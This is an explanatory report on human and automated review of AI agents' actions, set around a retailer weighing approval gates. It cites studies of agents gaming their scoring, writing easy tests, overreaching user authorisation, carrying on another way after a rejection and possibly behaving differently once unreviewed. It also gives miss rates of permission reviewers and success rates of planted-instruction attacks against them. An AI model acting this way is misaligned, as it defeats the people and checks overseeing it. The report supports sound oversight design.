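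MacDiarmid and colleagues found another remedy, which was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. The model still cheated on those tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, perhaps because it was no longer learning to do something it classed as forbidden. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it, so developers should use it alongside other measures.

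A third approach changes what the model gets credit for. In ordinary reward-based training, a good final result makes every step that led to it more likely, including a step whose only use was to make the final score easier to earn. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) score each step separately by how useful an overseer expects it to be, and later results don't affect that score.

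Suppose an agent forecasts how much stock a shop will need, then orders stock and earns a reward if the order matches the forecast. Under ordinary training, it could learn to make forecasts that are easy to match. With MONA, it would earn credit for a forecast only if the overseer thought it was sensible. In one of the paper's experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy to pass. MONA prevented this even though the overseer couldn't recognise the cheating, because the model no longer gained anything by preparing for it.

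MONA resembles an approval gate during training and has some of the same weaknesses. The agent still earns a reward for a single bad step if the overseer is convinced it is good, so MONA doesn't solve the problem that Wen and colleagues found. The agent may also fail to learn a good plan if the overseer can't see the point of its early steps. This second weakness may be acceptable in workplace review, since a payment shouldn't go through anyway if no reviewer can understand its purpose.

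OpenAI changed its release process after the GPT-4o update. It added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users react well to the model. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that alignment tests now affect its release decisions. These measures make serious failures less likely, and a business can reasonably prefer a developer that takes them.

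### What this changes in a decision to waive review

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and block no correct actions, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 2.5% for refunds, 0.33% for supplier orders, and 0.25% for contract changes and large payments. The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table is 0.8%. If the retailer's agent went wrong that often, refunds could go through without approval, but the other actions would need review.

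The 0.8% is not an estimate of the retailer's error rate, because cheating in a test isn't the same as making a wrong payment, and Gray Swan's scenarios may tempt an agent more often than normal work would. But it does mean that even the best score in the table can't justify waiving review of contracts. To justify that, the retailer needs its own records of what happened to the order or the money. The agent's own reports aren't enough, and neither is a fall in the number of rejections, since a more persuasive agent would also be rejected less often.

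Another weakness of a trial period is that the retailer only sees how the agent behaves while every proposal is reviewed, and the agent may behave differently afterwards. If the retailer waives review for a class of actions, staff should keep checking a random sample, and the agent should get no signal about which actions are in it. The waiver should also apply only to the version of the model used in the trial.

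These findings strengthen the case for a daily cap on refunds and narrow permissions for the agent, which limit the loss even if the agent behaves differently than it did in its tests. They don't mean that each refund needs individual approval again.

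## How well people catch bad proposals, and how to organise their review

The 13.6% catch rate in the retailer's calculations comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would take over most permission requests in the company's programming agent. To justify the change, Anthropic compared this reviewer with people.

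### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

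About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so programmers protecting their own work may do better. But the command was clearly dangerous, while a bad contract clause may look normal. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its post gives no false block rate for the testers or the program in this experiment. The 13.6% figure is believable for people who approve commands in the middle of other work, but it is a poor estimate for a lawyer whose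 job that morning is to read ten contract changes.

### Rejecting commands and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, programmers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it. If 0.5% of requests are dangerous, a user who rejects 3% could be stopping all of the dangerous ones or none.

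Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This shows that they are willing to refuse the agent, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan has many steps, and someone who objected to each step 3% of the time would reject about 39% of 16-step plans without examining any step more closely than a command. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the user found a mistake.

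Rejection rates for plans vary, too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite another coding system whose users approved 82% of plans. They also interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the code later. A retailer that approved a plan to pay suppliers wouldn't have a later chance to correct it.

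### Why people accept wrong suggestions

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the errors caused by automation bias into following bad advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, a buyer might approve an excessive order because the agent proposed it, or a lawyer might check the clause the agent highlighted and miss a problem in the one below it.

Wrong suggestions also mislead experienced reviewers, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product that the experimenters had in fact made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it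 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A reviewer of a fairly reliable agent should also expect a run of good suggestions followed by a bad one.

People don't always defer, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on a task in which they made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts also judged each sample before seeing AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake 29 times. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Still, these results are a reason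 not to assume that every reviewer will approve whatever the AI proposes. Where approval is required, some reviewers will distrust a sound proposal and wrongly block it.

People who review cases one at a time are particularly bad at catching a consistent bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was discriminatory. If the retailer's agent refused refunds more often to one group of customers, each refusal might look reasonable to a clerk who saw only that case.

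### When a person improves on the machine

A person who checks an AI system's work can make the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

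When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

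Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for it. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is a correlation.

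These averages aren't enough to decide whether to have an approval gate, since the retailer's order reviews save money even though they lower accuracy. But the results do suggest that reviewers should contribute information the agent lacks. A buyer who knows that the supplier is about to discontinue the product does this, whereas one who rereads the same stock figures as the agent may add nothing.

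### Experiments with agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the standard checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

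In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the standard checks, but in 23 it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing the program with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

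The other agent experiments deal more directly with approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers four different approval screens. Half of the proposals violated the user's instructions.

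| Experiment | Reviewers | How common bad proposals were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with a coding agent | A hidden defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest screen | 20 volunteers | One in two | 45.0% |
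| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 20 volunteers | One in two | 75.8% |

People did worst at catching bad proposals in the experiments where those were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that rarity was the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to expect laboratory catch rates in real reviews. One in 200 of the retailer's supplier orders is wrong, so a buyer who reviews 30 a day would see a wrong one about once every seven working days. The retailer would therefore have to work to achieve the 60% catch rate used in its calculations.

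### What repeated review does to reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months as they repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, which makes a general loosening of standards unlikely.

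Comments may have dropped because the agents improved. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out, though they think the drop points to habit. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews under time pressure.

Being careful in one kind of review also doesn't make people careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so training people about past incidents may change little.

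Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill they need, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. A buyer who hasn't planned an order for two years, for example, has little to compare the agent's figure with. Mitchell and colleagues add that newcomers may never learn the task. Much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and self-reports, so it is uncertain how fast skills decline.

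People may review an agent's proposals less well when the agent is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Choosing the reviewer

An expert reviewer is someone who could work out the right action from the original documents without the agent's help. Experience with AI tools does not substitute for this ability. In Dissanayake's experiment, self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of hidden defects and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the mammogram results support the same conclusion.

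The retailer would therefore send stock orders to a buyer and contract changes to a lawyer. It should define each reviewer's expertise narrowly, since Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also over-rely on AI just outside their own field. An employment lawyer, for example, may be the wrong reviewer for a shipping clause. Specialists' time is expensive, and reviews take longer when the right person is away.

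Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. This rules out a sales manager whose bonus depends on signed contracts, even one who knows the contracts well. The recommendation applies the maker-checker idea to incentives. Its drawback is that an independent reviewer often knows the deal less well.

### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence on approval screens. Their shortest screen briefly described the action. Others added the action's exact details, then the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fullest version reorganised the same facts around the action's consequence. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The screen quoted that instruction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, leaving the reviewer to draw the conclusion.

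| Screen | Bad proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the difference in bad approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. Neither screen did better than the other on violations that depended on a link across several steps.

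The fullest screen also led people to reject more sound proposals, which can cancel the benefit. For the retailer's supplier orders, the higher catch rate would save about $7.70 per order compared with the brief screen, but the extra false blocks would cost about $11.60 per order if each false block cost $200. The fullest screen saves money overall only if a false block costs less than about $130, so a doubtful buyer needs a cheap way to pause an order and ask a question. In practice, people who knew that most proposals were sound might reject sound ones less often than the volunteers, who saw an even mix of sound and bad proposals.

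A poor approval screen can make review pointless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative approval requests in 31 of 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In one report, approving a routine-looking setup script authorised whatever code it contained. The table sketches two approval screens for the same stock order at a retailer that limits stock to eight weeks' supply.

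| Part of the screen | Bad screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Agent wants to use the ordering tool" | Buy 1,200 kettles from the usual supplier at $8 each, total $9,600 |
| Instruction | Not shown | "Hold no more than eight weeks' supply" |
| Evidence | "Stock is running low" | 900 in stock, 100 sold per week, each figure linked to its source |
| Consequence | Not shown | Stock rises to 2,100, enough for 21 weeks |
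| Reversibility | Not shown | The retailer can cancel until 5 p.m. today |
| Gaps | Not shown | The warehouse count is six days old |
| Choices | A large "Approve" button, "Always allow" and a small "Deny" | "Approve this order", "Change", "Ask" and "Reject", all the same size |

On the good screen, a buyer can see in seconds that 21 weeks is more than eight. Software should fill in the action and the evidence from the systems' records, because the agent's account may be wrong. If any detail changes after approval, the order should come back for another decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a precedent for the "Change" button, an Amazon service that can hand an action to a person to correct before it runs.

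Such a screen costs money to build and introduces a new risk, because the reviewer may trust its statement of consequences even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues want researchers to test this with deliberately false summaries. Until then, the screen should link every figure to its source and show where information is missing.

### Judging before reading the agent's reasons

An agent's explanation can make a bad proposal more convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In the paper's last study, with 12 participants, a new display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

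According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, "The invoice total is on page two" helps because the reviewer can look there, while "The terms are in line with the market" gives the reviewer nothing to check quickly.

The same paper reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. At the retailer, the buyer would see the stock and sales figures, enter a quantity, and only then see the agent's order. For a contract, the lawyer would read the changed clause and note any objection before opening the agent's reasons. This also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgement.

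Judging first takes longer, and people may dislike it. If it adds five minutes to an order review, it costs the retailer $5, and the catch rate must rise by 20 percentage points to cover that. An extra half hour on a contract costs $30, and the catch rate must rise by 15 points. No experiment has measured the gain for orders or contracts, so the retailer should start with contracts and unusually large orders.

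### Time, workload and rotation

In Dissanayake's experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the result doesn't mean that participants would have resolved the other defects with five more minutes. Very short reviews are more worrying. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a test in which people had about a minute per résumé and followed the AI's racial preference up to 90% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did.

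Reviewers should have enough time to make the checks each case needs. If a buyer must open the stock count, recent sales and the supplier's terms, the retailer can time a few people doing that properly and allow that much time for each review. Forcing everyone to wait 30 seconds before approving would not ensure that they made the checks. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell. The delay probably grew because work sat in a queue.

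These experiments don't establish a safe number of reviews per day. The drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's test is a reason to stay well below 50 in one sitting, and to review even fewer when cases are harder. At ten minutes each, the retailer's 90 daily orders take 15 hours to review, so three buyers could each review 30 in five hours of work, split up by breaks.

People who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for which actions to allow, refuse or ask about. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received about 11 requests each instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action individually. The groups weren't fully comparable, partly because some participants joined the rules group without random assignment.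 Still, people who have asked to be consulted may review requests less carefully because they already feel protected.

Reviewers seem to stay alert only briefly after they see a failure. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The smaller group had only six people. If the effect is real, a quarterly warning email won't keep reviewers alert, which is one argument for planting test cases among real proposals.

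Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. Yu, Jia and colleagues also suggest rotation, along with rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them at a gate like the retailer's. One drawback of rotation is that a buyer who has just taken over a group of suppliers won't know which ones always ship late. The retailer could rotate buyers every few months and have each plan one order in ten from scratch. If that takes 20 minutes per order instead of ten, a buyer with 30 orders a day would spend an extra half hour a day staying in practice.

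### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of mistakes independently, together they catch 84%. For the retailer's average contract, the second review would cost $60 and prevent another $48 of expected loss, so it isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $50,000.

Two reviewers seldom fail independently, because a mistake that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. This was true even of a person and a program in Anthropic's results, where testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the program blocked but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that it missed. If the retailer's second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one misses, the loss must exceed $100,000 for the extra review to pay for itself.

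The retailer can make the second review more useful by having the two reviewers check different things. The lawyer could check the wording while a warehouse manager checks whether the delivery dates are possible. Each should decide before seeing the other's verdict. Otherwise, the second reviewer may assume the first has done the work, and the first may check less carefully because someone else will look.

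### Freedom to reject

Reviewers need the authority to stop an action and no reason to fear using it. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A buyer whose manager counts completed orders will learn to approve, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, from its interviews, that delivery pressure has this effect on programmers. The retailer should accept losses from reasonable false blocks as part of having a gate, and not hold them against the buyer. This will lead to delays and some needless rejections. Rewarding rejections would be no better than rewarding completed orders, since a buyer could then earn credit by blocking sound ones.

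A rejection also has to stop the agent. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a buyer rejects an order for 1,200 kettles, the agent might propose two orders of 600 or try a different supplier. The software should apply the rejection to the order's purpose as well as its exact details, and show any new kettle order to the same buyer alongside the earlier rejection.

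## Using software to approve or block actions

Better screens, longer reviews and specialist reviewers all take more of people's time. An automated reviewer costs little per action and doesn't get tired, so several companies now use one instead of a person to approve actions. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*).

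### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sequence of checks, starting with fixed rules. These allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also let the agent edit files in its project folder, where programmers can usually see and reverse each edit. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends those broad enough to let the agent run any code.

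A language model separate from the agent checks most other actions in two stages. In the first, it gives only a yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material in the second stage, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic's system uses the slower reasoning only on those that are flagged.

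Both stages use a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or sending private data outside the company. A clear request from the user can override many of these blocks, but anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of branches (parallel versions of a program's code).

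When the software blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The agent may not comply, so after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software pauses auto mode and asks the user.

The retailer could design a refund gate the same way. Fixed rules would allow order lookups, the fast check would approve a $40 refund to the original card, and the slower check would examine a refund to a new card. If the agent proposed three bad refunds in a row, a clerk would take over the conversation.

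### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's reasons

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's messages, because an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

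Anthropic tested giving the reviewer different information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overreaching actions. Showing it only the actions led to the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

The drawback is that the reviewer may lack a fact it needs. If an agent cancels a computing job by number, for example, the command doesn't show whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps on several models in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. When the models had the rules about which jobs the agent could cancel, but not the results from its tools, they missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations. When they also had the tool results, they missed 4%.

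A reviewer can get facts without the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the reviewer the result. The retailer's harness could likewise look up which card was used to pay for an order and show that to the automated reviewer alongside the proposed refund.

### Anthropic's results

In March, Anthropic reported how each stage performed on three sets of actions. One set contained ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. Another contained real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

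| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: share blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage correctly flagged. That is reasonable for a programmer who wants few interruptions. A business with costlier mistakes could instead have a person review every action the first stage flags. The first-stage rates come from coding and may not apply to supplier orders. If they did, a buyer would review about eight of the retailer's 90 daily orders, and about 7% of the wrong orders would go through without review.

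The 17% figure is rough. It means the software missed about nine of 52 cases, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That range assumes the 52 cases are a fair sample of overreaching actions, but they include only those that somebody noticed, and the unnoticed ones may also be harder for software to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. The retailer's agent would face the same problem whenever a customer writes "just sort it out".

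Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research. The miss rate on artificial attacks designed to find the reviewer's weaknesses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these figures aren't the miss rate in ordinary use.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10 (deleting rows from a live database rated 7), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

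Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were or how often it flagged each mode. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people typically use it, but it doesn't show that auto mode cuts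 serious harm by more than half.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 requests to tidy up or restart parts of simulated computer systems. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the test's answer key, 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (20%).

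Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 actions it did examine, or 70%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote vague requests and put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They call this a stress test and say its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

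In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of these, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, one request was to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

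Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Sound actions blocked, original request | Sound actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
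| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers' answers vary from run to run. When the agents first did the tasks, the miss rates were 54% for Claude Code, 93% for Codex and 80% for Qwen Code. Each product also reviewed different actions, the ones its own agent proposed, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

Missing rules do not fully explain the high miss rates. Anthropic's instructions treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so a vague request should have led to more blocks. On such requests in the first run, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

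Writing the permissions down helps prevent out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the scope stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences stating the scope came from the answer key, and a real company's rules will have gaps. The retailer could state that refunds may go only to the card that paid for the order, and only to the customer in the conversation, and ordinary software can enforce both rules exactly.

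### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI built a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

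Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has its own version, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that can open files before it decides, because whether a script is safe to run depends on its contents. They also ran the same cases through the model repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that its instructions were unclear. The retailer could test its own reviewer this way at very little cost.

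| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and agent's actions | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages | The action in context, plus files it opens |
| How often it blocks | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | About 4% of the actions it reviews |
| Overreaching actions missed, by the developer's own test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases | No published figure |
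| When a person comes in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | When the agent asks, or after repeated refusals stop it | After some blocks, in about 7% of chats |

These figures can't show which reviewer is best. OpenAI's artificial cases may be easier than Anthropic's real ones, and each company counts blocks among a different group of actions. Without a miss rate, Cursor's low number of interruptions could mean that its reviewer is either accurate or lenient.

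OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex's reviewer can see more than Claude Code's without seeing the agent's hidden reasoning. Even with this extra information, it had a high miss rate in Yang's test. The reviewer separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 30 medium-risk actions low authorisation ratings but approved 16 of them, nearly always commenting that the action was small, contained or reversible. A refund reviewer that worked like this might approve a $30 refund that the policy forbids because the amount is small.

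Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run a test of planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer stopped a good share of the attacks. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no reviewer, so their resistance came mostly from the models and not from auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

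### Current defaults

Auto mode became generally available on July 10, 2026, and on August 14 Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. Automated runs with no person present also start with manual approval, and the software refuses any action that would need it. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another mode generally keep that mode.

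Cursor's Auto-review is the default for new users. In May 2026, the user was still Codex's default reviewer, according to OpenAI's documentation, and Auto-review was optional, but it already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. The company's principle, as described in *Running Codex safely*, is to let everyday low-risk actions run and to stop higher-risk ones for review, which software can now do.

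### Whether software should replace people

The case for replacing human reviewers with software is strongest where nobody was reviewing carefully anyway. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that its 1,053 testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the program did. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

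Software can also make it worthwhile to review actions that involve too little money to justify a person's time. Suppose an automated check costs the retailer 5 cents per refund, and every blocked refund goes to a clerk who always decides correctly and whose time costs $3 per review. With Anthropic's March rates, the check saves about 76 cents per refund, or $680 a day. With the rates from Ji's test, it loses about 45 cents per refund, mostly because it sends 178 refunds a day to the clerk. The retailer therefore needs clear refund rules before it installs such a check.

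One argument for keeping human reviewers is that an agent and its automated reviewer may miss the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. Suppose the retailer's agent makes five bad contract changes, two of them because it misreads a type of clause that the reviewer also misreads. If the reviewer misses those two and catches 83% of the other three, it stops about half of the five on average. A test that included only clauses the reviewer reads correctly would put its catch rate at 83%.

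The evidence for shared blind spots is indirect. Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to a stronger model from each developer. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which counts as a block. In another test, that model blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intention. Neither group tested whether a reviewer is more likely to miss mistakes by an agent from its own family of models.

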